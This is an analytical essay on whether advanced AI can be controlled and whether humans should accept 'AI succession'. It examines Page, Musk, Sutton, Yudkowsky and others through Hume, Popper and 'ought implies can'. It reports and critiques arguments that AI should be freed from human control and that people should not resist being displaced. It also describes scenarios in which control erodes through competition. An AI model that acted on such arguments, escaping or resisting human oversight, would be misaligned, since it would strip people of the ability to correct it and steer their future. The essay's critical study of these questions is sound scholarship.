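# Motivated reasoning and is–ought slippage in predictions about whether AI can be controlled

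## Whether AI can be controlled and whether it should be

People disagree about whether humans will be able to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They also disagree about whether humans should, since some people would welcome a future in which AI systems are in charge. The first question is about a forecast and the second is about values, but people who agree on one often agree on the other. One possible explanation is that wanting an outcome distorts a person's forecast, which is a form of motivated reasoning. Another is that the forecast distorts what the person wants, because they move from "this will happen" to "this should happen" without giving a reason (is–ought slippage). The person may also have a good reason for connecting the two.

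### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and then its chief executive, mixed the two questions in an argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, reconstructed the evening partly from interviews with two people who attended. By its account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia should go ahead, and finally called Musk a "specieist" [sic], meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms.

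Page began with a forecast, and Musk replied with a grimmer version of it. Page then said what people should do, and finally criticized Musk's morals. Neither of these later remarks bears on Musk's prediction, because machines might destroy humanity even if it were prejudiced to object.

A fuller account than the newspaper's makes Page look more careful. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was one of the guests, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page thought life should spread through the galaxy and argued that it could do so only in digital form. The first claim is a value and the second is factual, and together they give a reason to want digital life. Page also held that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.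 Page at times accused Musk of being a specieist, which, fair or not, does not answer that question.

Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* dates the quarrel to 2013, citing Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, but Tegmark, who was there, gives July 18, 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified in April 2026 that the insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He was suing OpenAI at the time, and according to CTV News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury found that he had brought the case too late, after a trial in which lawyers repeatedly attacked his credibility. Metz and colleagues add a second motive, his anger at losing the AI company DeepMind to Google. The testimony is therefore weak evidence of why Musk founded OpenAI. There is better evidence that the quarrel took place and of roughly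 what the two men said.

### Succession, and two ways of welcoming it

In AI succession, which Page looked forward to and Musk feared, AI systems replace humans as the beings that steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Successionism is the view that AI succession is desirable, or that people should accept it. Expecting AI succession doesn't by itself make someone a successionist, since a person can expect it and hate the thought of it.

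Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York the previous September. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it around the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and the reporter concludes that this is not a fringe view. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because guests at such an event already have an interest in the idea. Faggella also told a speaker who dissented that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

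Successionists can want different things. Control successionism is the view that AI systems, acting of their own accord, should replace human judgement in steering the future. Experiential successionism is the view that the experiences of AI minds could make a universe without humans or other living things worth having, and perhaps better than the present one.

A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who cares only about humans might want AI to govern because it would look after them better than politicians do. Someone else might think digital minds would make excellent successors and still want humans to decide when, or whether, to make way for them. At Faggella's gathering, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and that people should then take it "off the leash", letting it direct its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select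 group of people to make it through. A researcher from a large AI company went further and said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

### What "control" refers to

Much of the confusion comes from the word "control", which people apply to at least three things:

- A particular AI system. Controllability is whether people can make a given AI system do what they intend and correct it when it does not.
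- The development of AI. Stoppability is whether governments, firms or the public can halt or delay the development of more advanced AI.
- The long-run future. Humans control this if they go on steering it, that is, if AI succession does not happen.

Whether people can control an AI system is a separate question from whether they can stop its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. They think nobody could control such a system, so they urge governments to stop its development, which they believe governments can do. The start-up Mechanize has published an essay arguing that technological progress is inevitable. Even if that is true, the resulting machines may or may not do what their owners tell them. The spread of cars, for example, would have been hard to prevent, but drivers can still control them.

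A finding that an AI system is controllable is easily mistaken for a prediction that humans will stay in control in the long run. Suppose an engineer correctly shows that her company's AI follows every instruction and shuts down on request. She reports that the AI is under control, and a listener takes this to mean that humans will keep running things. But suppose fifty companies have equally obedient systems, and each tells its AI to beat the competition. Each company finds that waiting for a human to approve decisions loses it business, so it waits a little less every year. Eventually people approve nothing that matters, even though no system has disobeyed anyone.

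Accounts of the Napa quarrel contain the same ambiguity. Metz and colleagues write that it framed a debate over whether the technology should be controlled or set free. To a regulator, setting a technology free means leaving companies alone, but Page, at least as Tegmark reports it, was talking about freeing the digital minds themselves. A person could favour light regulation of AI companies and still want every system those companies build to stay firmly under human command, and many people in the industry say they want both.

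The phrase "stop or enslave" has a similar problem. Stopping digital minds means preventing their development, whereas only a system that already exists can be enslaved. An objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the other. If it is wrong to enslave a digital mind, that might even be a reason not to create one.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described the general form of the slip in the 1740 volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that writers on morals state for some time what is and is not the case, and then, without notice, every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". He asked them to explain the change, because he could not see how the new kind of statement could follow from statements so unlike it. For example, a teenager might tell his parents that everyone at the party will be drinking, so they should let him drink too. His forecast may be right,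 but his conclusion also needs a premise, such as the principle that children may do whatever their friends do, which his parents can reject once he says it aloud.

Tegmark sums up Page's position as the belief that digital life is the "natural and desirable" next step in cosmic evolution, which joins a factual claim to a value judgment. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a shorter version from Page, in which superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution". Evolution also produces parasites, so being its next step does not make something desirable. Page did have the missing premise, that life ought to spread, but the short version omits it, and a critic would want to dispute that premise.

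Forecasts can still properly affect attitudes, as Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, shows. Alexander had supposed that an unbridgeable difference in values separated Page from Musk, but then found that he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, AIs have recognisable hopes, make art, split into political factions and settle the galaxy while remembering humans fondly. In the other, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Both futures are forms of AI succession, but Alexander could accept something like the first and regards the second as a catastrophe, because he cares whether the successors are conscious, are distinct individuals, and have any curiosity or art.

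He then adds a condition about how the successors gain power. If an alien fleet were on its way to kill humanity and take the Earth, he would want humans to fight it off, however advanced the aliens were, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not take over by force.

Alexander's attitude depends on his forecast without is–ought slippage, because he states the values that connect them. Two people with the same values can disagree about succession because they expect different kinds of AI. We should therefore expect people's predictions to correlate with what they want even when they reason well, so the correlation alone can't show that anyone is reasoning badly.

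Sometimes people drop the question of what ought to happen without answering it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, who argues that people who accept human-level AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. This seems plausible, but it is a psychological claim, so an argument about logic cannot settle it.

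### Wishes that shape forecasts

Motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence, is harder to spot than an is–ought gap, which is visible in the text of an argument. The finished argument may look sound even when the reasoning behind it was motivated. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and the wish influences which memories come to mind and which rules of evidence seem right. If the person cannot build such a case, they give up the conclusion. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing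 than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy and light coffee drinkers showed no such difference.

If Kunda is right, wishes should influence beliefs most where the evidence is thin or ambiguous. Forecasts about machines that do not yet exist seem to fit that description, which is a reason to look for the effect in them but not evidence that it occurs.

Desirability bias is a narrower idea. It means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, as when a football supporter gives her own team better odds than others do from the same league table. But the cause can also run the other way, since some people support a team because it wins. Similarly, someone who has concluded that controlling AI is hopeless may come to like the idea of AI succeeding humans, and an outsider who met him afterwards could easily think that this preference had led to his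 forecast.

### Four combinations

The usual labels obscure much of the difference between what people predict about AI and what they value. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports on an essay by David A. Price, who was used to thinking of two camps, optimists who expected no trouble in fitting AI to human interests and "doomers" who wanted a time-out before AI exterminated everyone. Then he met people who asked what the big deal was. They don't fit on a scale from hopeful to fearful, because that scale measures forecasts and these people differ from both camps in their values. Tegmark had earlier sorted opinion by when human-level AI would arrive and whether it would be a good thing, but the second question combines a forecast with a value judgment. The table below separates the two and uses "control" to mean controllability, people's ability to direct and correct advanced AI systems.

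| | Expects control to be possible | Expects control to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wants or accepts AI succession | The unnamed biologist in Vox, who would set AI a task and then let it off the leash | Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who says AI could displace humans and that they should not resist (Obsolete) |
| Does not want AI succession | Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who says AI can be just a tool (Vox) | Yudkowsky and Soares; Musk, as he spoke in 2015 (Metz and colleagues) |

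Some of these placings are rough. Carson, the dissenting speaker at Faggella's symposium, said only that there is an option in which AI stays a tool. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, make the stronger claim that AI will be easy to control. Alexander doesn't fit in either row because his answer depends on which kind of AI is coming. Page is also hard to place. His remark that the best intelligence would win suggests the right-hand column, but he also objected to people enslaving digital minds, which would make little sense if he thought nobody could do it. According to Tegmark, he worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia, so he evidently thought people could at least slow development.

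If forecasts simply followed wishes, people who want succession would expect control to fail and people who dread it would expect control to hold, so only the top right and bottom left cells would be filled. Yudkowsky and Soares dread succession but expect control to fail, so simple wishful thinking cannot explain their view.

A different motive may be at work. Fear may raise estimates of risk, as it seems to in people who are afraid of flying. Or the relevant wish may have little to do with succession. Metz and colleagues observe that some of the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it, and that they justify this by the belief that only they can keep it safe. Believing that AI is very dangerous is useful to someone in that position, but less obviously useful to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want people to stop building it. With enough motives to choose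 from, one could explain a person in any cell of the table, so the explanation is worth something only if whoever offers it names the motive beforehand and finds a way to measure it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's place in the table also does not show that they are free of desirability bias. A bias can shift an estimate without changing which side of the line it falls on, so their estimate might be even more pessimistic if they did not want so badly to be wrong.

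## What follows from the claim that AI cannot be stopped

Whether anyone can stop or delay AI development is a question of fact, but people often treat an answer as settling what they should do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. William Dally of the chip-maker Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause that he didn't think it was going to happen. The study argues that such beliefs make a legislator's job easier, because opposing a force of nature seems a waste of effort. But a senator who predicts there will be no pause is partly predicting what senators will do.

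Someone who starts from Dally's premise can get a long way in small steps:

1. Nobody can stop the development of more advanced AI.
2. So nobody has a duty to stop it. (This needs the premise that people have a duty to do only what they can do.)
3. So nobody should try to stop it. (This needs the premise that people should not attempt what they cannot achieve.)
4. So people should welcome it. (This needs the premise that people should welcome whatever is bound to happen.)
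5. So people should hasten it. (This needs the premise that anything people should welcome is better sooner than later.)

The argument is valid with the bracketed premises included. People usually leave them out, as Hume complained that moralists did, and most of these premises look doubtful once stated.

The philosopher Karl Popper went through much the same sequence with socialism as a teenager. He described it in *Against What May Be Called the Cynical Interpretation of History* (2008), a lecture from late in his life. At sixteen and a half he accepted a supposedly scientific proof that socialism must come. It then seemed to him criminal to fight socialism and everyone's duty to help bring it about, although he could see that the communists often lied. He believed this for about eight weeks. After the police shot several of his young companions at a demonstration, he asked himself whether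 he had ever checked the proof, and admitted that he had not.

Popper avoided the conclusion by doubting the forecast. He could also have accepted the forecast and rejected the duty. *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism* (Kamenka, 1962) shows this by quoting the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding, who held that recognising a necessity is different from working for it, so a person could be convinced that socialism would finally win and still fight against it.

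### Ought implies can

The step from "nobody can stop AI" to "nobody has a duty to stop it" relies on the principle that philosophers call "ought" implies "can". On this principle, nobody has a duty to do something they cannot do, such as lift a truck with their bare hands. Vranas (2007) defends a careful version in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. In his sense, a person can do something if she has the ability (the skills, physical capacities and knowledge) and the opportunity to use it. He argues that a duty to do something gives a person a reason to do it, and that a reason for action has to be a reason for something she could do.

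This version defines inability narrowly. A chess player who usually loses to an opponent is still able to beat him, and a woman who "cannot" bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to reach in. When people say that nobody can stop AI, they often mean that an attempt would probably fail or that governments don't want to try. Neither is inability in Vranas's sense, so neither cancels a duty.

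What follows from "nobody can stop AI" also depends on whether "nobody" means no single country or no group of countries. One country may be unable to stop AI development worldwide while the major powers could do so if they agreed. That country would then have no duty to stop AI on its own, but it might have a duty to seek the agreement.

But if even the major powers acting together could not stop AI, the principle would support the conclusion that nobody has a duty to stop it. It would not support any of the later conclusions on the list. A doctor who cannot save a patient has no duty to save him, but it doesn't follow that she should stop treating him, be glad that he is dying or hasten his death.

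Some philosophers reject the principle itself. *Counterexamples to ought implies can* gives a case from Michael Stocker, in which a man sees broken glass on a path where children walk barefoot. Before he can pick it up, some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. He can complain that they are preventing him from doing what he ought to do, which suggests that he still ought to do it. Vranas replies that in such cases the duty lapses when the inability begins, and that new duties usually take its place. If robbers take a debtor's money ten minutes before his loan falls due, he no longer has a duty to repay it on time, but he has a new duty to repay it as soon as he can.

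Ordinary speakers don't always agree with Vranas. In an experiment that Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) report in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, participants read about Adams, who had promised to meet a friend at noon but at 11:45 was too far away to arrive on time. When his car had broken down, 68% denied that he still ought to meet his friend. When he had stayed at home because he didn't feel like going, 60% said that he still ought to. He was equally unable to arrive on time in both versions, so the difference seems to come from blame. A defender of "ought implies can" could say that these participants were using "ought" to scold Adams. Henne and colleagues think that it is philosophers who have confused duty with blame. Bradley argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" shifts with context and that the principle is false in many contexts,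 so arguments cannot in general rely on it.

The dispute matters for AI because any inability to stop it may be partly self-inflicted. If governments and companies were once able to stop AI but then spent ten years making that impossible, they would resemble the Adams who stayed at home. Many people would say they still ought to stop it, but on Vranas's view they would probably owe the public something else instead, such as help coping with the results.

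### Coming eventually and coming soon

"AI is coming" may mean that someone will build superhuman AI at some point, or that today's AI companies will build it within a few years using current methods, and that humans will then lose control of the future. A person can have good evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

Dally argued that AI algorithms are public and that anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button. This is a good reason to think that people cannot un-invent existing AI, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can delay more advanced AI, because developers train it on large numbers of specialised chips, which have to be shipped physically.

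*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher, 2025), a historian's account of the debate, distinguishes "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, from sceptics. Fisher argues that the two groups disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works, including the right time frame for predictions and the path that development will take. He adds that the transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument. Even if they can meet it, the profound effect they predict could come at many different dates and leave humans in charge, so precautions could still matter.

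### What a delay is worth

Suppose that superhuman AI is certain to arrive, and that on the current schedule it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a five-year delay would give researchers time to make it safer, cutting the chance to 15%. The AI arrives either way, but the delay lowers the risk by five percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 400 million lives in expectation (0.05 × 8 billion).

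Delay could also cause deaths, because AI that went well might cure diseases sooner. About 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years. Even on the extravagant assumption that good AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the delay would save more lives than it lost. If it cut the risk only from 20% to 17%, it would save 240 million lives. On the same assumption, it would lose about as many, because the AI would have had only an 80% chance of going well and preventing those 300 million deaths. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will value delay much more.

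These numbers are invented, and a delay could make things worse, for example if careful companies waited while careless ones carried on. That would be a proper argument against delay. But the example assumed from the start that AI is certain to arrive, so that certainty is not a reason to reject a delay.

A similar calculation applies to an effort that will probably fail. Let p be the chance that it succeeds, B the benefit if it does, H the harm that a failed attempt would do, and C the cost of making the attempt. The effort is worth making if

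p × B − (1 − p) × H − C

is greater than zero. Take a campaign with a 10% chance of winning the five-year delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. The chance of success contributes 0.10 × 5, or half a percentage point of risk, which is worth 40 million lives in expectation. If failure does no harm, that would justify a very expensive campaign.

Suppose a failed campaign would add one percentage point to the risk, because one cautious country would pause alone while a reckless rival took the lead. The expected harm is 0.90 × 1, or 0.9 points, which outweighs the half-point gain, so the campaign shouldn't go ahead. If failure would add only 0.2 points, the expected harm is 0.18 points and the campaign is worth making unless it costs too much.

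The premise that people should not attempt what they cannot achieve is therefore sometimes roughly right, depending on p and H. The possible benefit of success drops out of the calculation only when p is zero, and Blumenthal's "I don't think it's going to happen" implies a probability well above zero. The test becomes unreliable when p is a guess at something like one in a billion, because a large enough B would then justify almost anything, but a one-in-ten chance doesn't raise that problem.

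Anyone who wants to hasten AI concedes that its arrival date depends on what people do. If effort can bring AI forward by five years, people could also choose not to make that effort. Anyone who favours hastening it would then need to argue that the benefits of an earlier arrival outweigh any risk the haste adds.

### "If I do not build it, someone else will"

People who work on AI can accept all this and still say that their own choice changes nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes on the philosopher Jonathan Glover, has an older example of this argument. A scientist thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would take it if she didn't.

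The consequences of taking a job in AI give a person no reason to refuse it if the world would be the same whether or not she took it. The world would be the same only if her replacement started about as soon, worked about as well and was no more careful than she is. An ordinary engineer at a large AI company with thousands of applicants may well have such a replacement, but the founder of a company a year ahead of its rivals does not, because without him AI would probably come later.

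Her refusal must also have no effect on other people's choices. Pomona College's notes from 2021 describe what Glover calls spirals, using the example of a party that always loses. Its supporters think voting for it is pointless, so fewer of them do, which makes it look even more pointless. A single vote can help prevent that. An engineer's resignation might similarly make it easier for her colleagues to resign. Spirals can also encourage companies to build AI, since, as Fisher observes, the belief that AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to get there first. Each company that announces that others will build AI anyway gives them a reason to hurry.

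The argument may hold for one actor, but it fails for all of them together. Suppose that five companies, and no others, could each build the same system by 2030. Each can truthfully say that if it drops out, another will build the system by then. But if all five drop out, nobody will. A government with authority over all five therefore cannot use this excuse, and neither can a group of governments that together have that authority.

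Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, still have difficulty with the individual case. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that if no single act makes a difference, consequentialism seems unable to condemn any of them, even though the results are bad when enough people act that way. One response appeals to fairness, since a person who stops helping to push a broken-down car may be treating the others unfairly even if the car keeps moving. But fairness gives a company much less reason to hold back when none of its rivals is doing so.

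A company that builds AI only because others would do it anyway should be happy with a rule that stops everyone, since the rule removes its only reason for building. If it lobbies against every such rule, it probably has other reasons for building, though it might fairly object that a particular rule would not bind its foreign rivals. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* notes that people mostly use this argument when they have something to gain from the act, and attributes part of its appeal to wishful thinking combined with self-interest. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong in a given case.

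Some AI developers say instead that if they don't build AI, someone worse will. This argument assumes that their choice affects the outcome, and it may be a good reason to build. It holds only if the company is safer than whoever would take its place and if joining the race doesn't push everyone else to go faster. Several rival companies can make the same argument, even though they can't all be the safest.

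### Siding with whatever is coming

In chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper attacked the long-standing premise that people should welcome whatever is bound to happen. He called it moral futurism and compared it with moral positivism, which holds that the only moral standard is the one that already exists, and hence that might is right. Moral futurism holds instead that "coming might is right". As Popper points out, today is the future of the past, so if holding power today doesn't make a regime good, holding it later won't either. By the futurist's standard, a Frenchman who in 1940 sincerely expected Germany to win the war would have had to approve of Nazism, and then to revise his morals as the news from the front changed.

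Popper adds that a futurist who calls conservatives cowards for siding with those in power is open to the same charge, since he sides with those he expects to be in power later. Popper suspects that people find it hard to resist joining the winning side.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds something close to moral futurism in essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the paper, both present advanced AI as the natural result of human progress. Amodei writes that simple moral intuitions eventually lead to democracy and Enlightenment values, and that AI offers a chance to get there faster, which makes opposing AI look like resisting moral clarity. The charge is only partly fair to Amodei, because he evidently values democracy for its own sake and would presumably not give it up if he learned that dictatorship was coming instead.

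The best defence of going along with the future is that adapting to a fixed outcome can be prudent. The Marxist philosopher Maurice Cornforth, replying to Popper in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (1968), compared the laws of social development with those of thermodynamics. Because engineers know that no engine can run without fuel, they design engines that use fuel well instead of pursuing perpetual motion. Popper, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, less flatteringly compared such foresight to telling passengers which side of the boat they had better gather on. But that advice can be useful. If AI will soon do most office work, it makes sense to retrain people and rewrite tax law.

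Giving way can be prudent. A garrison with no hope of relief may save lives by surrendering early. The young Popper thought similarly that what must come should meet as little resistance as possible. The commander can surrender without thinking that the enemy deserves to win, but surrender is prudent only if he is right that no relief is coming and that fighting on wouldn't win better terms. Cornforth thought Marx's laws were as well confirmed as those of thermodynamics, and someone who shared his confidence would have adapted to a revolution that never came in most rich countries. If the date or form of AI's arrival is not yet settled, people who adapt too early give up things they could have kept.

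A different defence appeals to the wisdom of later generations. In *moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he cares what a future version of himself, who had learned and reflected more, would think of his choices today. A reply there objects that his future self might be brainwashed. If so, the learning and reflection deserve respect, and the later date is at best a rough sign of them. After an AI succession, the later generations might be AI systems, and their approval of their own rise to power would prove very little.

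### Arguing from "should" to "can"

People also make the mistake in the other direction. Someone who believes that AI will cure cancer may conclude that nobody should stop it, and then that nobody can. But governments can stop useful things. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, despite objections from people who thought this was a terrible mistake.

The opposite camp tends to argue that humanity can stop AI because it must. But the need to do something doesn't make it possible, since an asteroid could be too large to deflect however badly people needed to. This error is harder to spot because the principle that "ought" implies "can" seems to permit it, since a duty to stop AI would imply that we can. But the danger shows only that stopping AI would be very good. Under that principle, we must show that we can stop AI before we can show that we have a duty to, so the argument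 assumes its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think governments can stop AI, therefore need evidence about what governments can enforce, which a forecast of human extinction doesn't provide.

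## Richard Sutton's argument for AI succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, both predicts AI succession and welcomes it. He won the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he said that people should not resist succession but should "embrace it and prepare for it". *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes the talk and calls Sutton a collaborationist.

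Sutton gave separate reasons for the forecast and for the welcome in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025).

### The four steps

His argument for the forecast runs as follows:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
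3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence (AI more intelligent than any human).
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable.

Sutton's claim that there is no world authority bears directly on whether AI research can be stopped, since it is his reason for thinking that nobody will halt it. His prediction that researchers will go past human level also bears directly on this. His claim that they will work out intelligence is a forecast about science, and is relevant to stopping the research only because it assumes they are free to continue. His claim about resources and power concerns the long-run future. None of the four claims is about whether people can control AI. Sutton doesn't argue here that people will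 be unable to direct an AI system or switch it off, so he belongs less firmly among those who expect control to fail than his talk of succession suggests.

The conclusion also covers outcomes other than AI succession. If people with AI implants end up steering the future, humans of a sort will still be in charge. Sutton has left this possibility open for years. *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), from Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific adviser, describes the goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence.

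Sutton told Patel that the four steps seemed "clear and sure to happen", but small doubts about each step add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is high enough to take very seriously but does not make it inevitable.

### Objections to the steps

People can agree on a single issue even when they disagree about how to run the world. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous AI advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

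Sutton could reply that France and China never signed the 1963 treaty, and that China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty was still worth having because the holdouts added comparatively little fallout, but a single holdout that built a superintelligence might defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. Sutton therefore needs to claim only that no agreement will hold everywhere forever, which is plausible. But an agreement that held for thirty years would matter a great deal to the people alive during that time.

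The lack of a world authority may not last, either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas, would become a de facto world government. That government might be able to stop everyone else, but it would have gained its power through AI, so this is a poor reason to expect humans to stay in charge.

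The prediction that researchers will "eventually" work out intelligence is hard to dispute because it has no date. Elsewhere, Sutton has put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades. One of his reasons for caution, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things. He said that the field had needed a reliable fix for 40 years and still didn't have one.

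Sutton's argument relies on humanity's present disunity, but he estimates that superintelligence may be decades away. The argument works only if politics stays much as it is until then, and he gives no reason to expect this.

Taking AI past human level would require one or many human decisions, and Sutton is predicting how people will make them. He has a fair case, because human level is not a natural stopping place. As he pointed out to Patel, each child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas a digital mind could learn once and pass everything on to its copies. Ten thousand copies of one good scientist would already outdo any human laboratory. But people would still have to pay for the computers and switch them on. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, largely shares Sutton's forecast but draws the opposite practical conclusion. According to Axios' *First look* (2026),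 it accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence for good but wants them to delay it until 2040.

The last step, from intelligence to power, is the weakest. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were probably cleverer than the politicians who decided how to use it. An AI system could likewise be far more intelligent than its owners and still do what they ask, in which case the owners would gain the resources and power. Sutton's four steps don't address whether AI can be controlled. To reach his conclusion, he has to add either that AI systems will escape human control or that people will hand control over, perhaps because competition pushes them to give up decisions a few at a time.

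In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes the related argument about jobs that factors other than capability decide what AI does in the real world. He allows that this might change if AI systems began improving themselves.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, raised a less successful objection when he debated Sutton in Toronto in 2023. He said that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* The dodo may be a counterexample, but Sutton's step doesn't require extermination. Humans have not wiped out chimpanzees, but humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests.

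### Why Sutton welcomes succession

Patel accepted all four steps, so they spent the rest of their conversation discussing how to feel about the result. Sutton said succession could turn out well or badly, although three months earlier in Singapore he had called the likely outcome an "unalloyed good".

Sutton's broadest reason for welcoming AI succession is that he sees it as a stage in the history of the universe. He divides that history into four stages, in which dust collects into stars, stars produce planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can make an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence, but people who design a mind understand it and can therefore change it. The minds they design will go on to design others. Sutton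 thinks humans should be proud of starting this.

He also compares AIs to children. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. In Toronto he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. These are objections to exercising control, and they would be pointless if he thought control was impossible.

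His remaining reason is humanity's record, which he called far from perfect. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad".

### Patel's objections

Patel replied that kinship with AIs does little to settle whether we should hand them power. Nazis were human, yet people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazi. So even if AIs count as our children, we still need to know what they will be like.

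Sutton answered that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bomb or runs a nation state. That is true, but people without that influence still have good reason to care whether a Nazi controls the bomb. Sutton had gone further in The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024), a podcast episode subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". He is right in the sense that nobody directs human history as a whole. Nobody directs the English language either, but its speakers shape it together, and they would lose something if only machines spoke it.

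Sutton then said that a lot depends on how people feel about change. Those who think the present is very good will be suspicious of change, and he is open to it because he thinks the present is bad. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian fed up with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed.

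Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled because "we are here first". He thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go one's own way, because other people will insist on something else and the result will be conflict. He thinks people do better to work towards local goals, such as looking after their families. Patel suggested a middle course, in which people treat AIs as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Patel said there probably aren't, but that people still raise children without such agreement.

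Sutton then made his largest concession, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If succession will come whatever people choose, it won't be voluntary for anyone who would have refused it, and Sutton himself says that humanity doesn't agree on such things. He may have meant only that people should have a say in how succession happens, but that would still require someone to be able to hold back an AI or a company that wouldn't wait.

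### What his dissatisfaction reveals

Sutton's remark that he is open to change because the present is bad is evidence about his values, and it explains why he finds succession less alarming than Patel does. It also means that, by those values, he has something to gain if his forecast is right, so desirability bias could occur.

Sutton's remark doesn't show that the bias occurred. It is about how people feel about change, not how likely change is, and none of the four steps in his argument is about the state of the world. Someone who loved the present could accept all four. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation of views like Sutton's, but one sentence in an interview isn't enough to confirm it.

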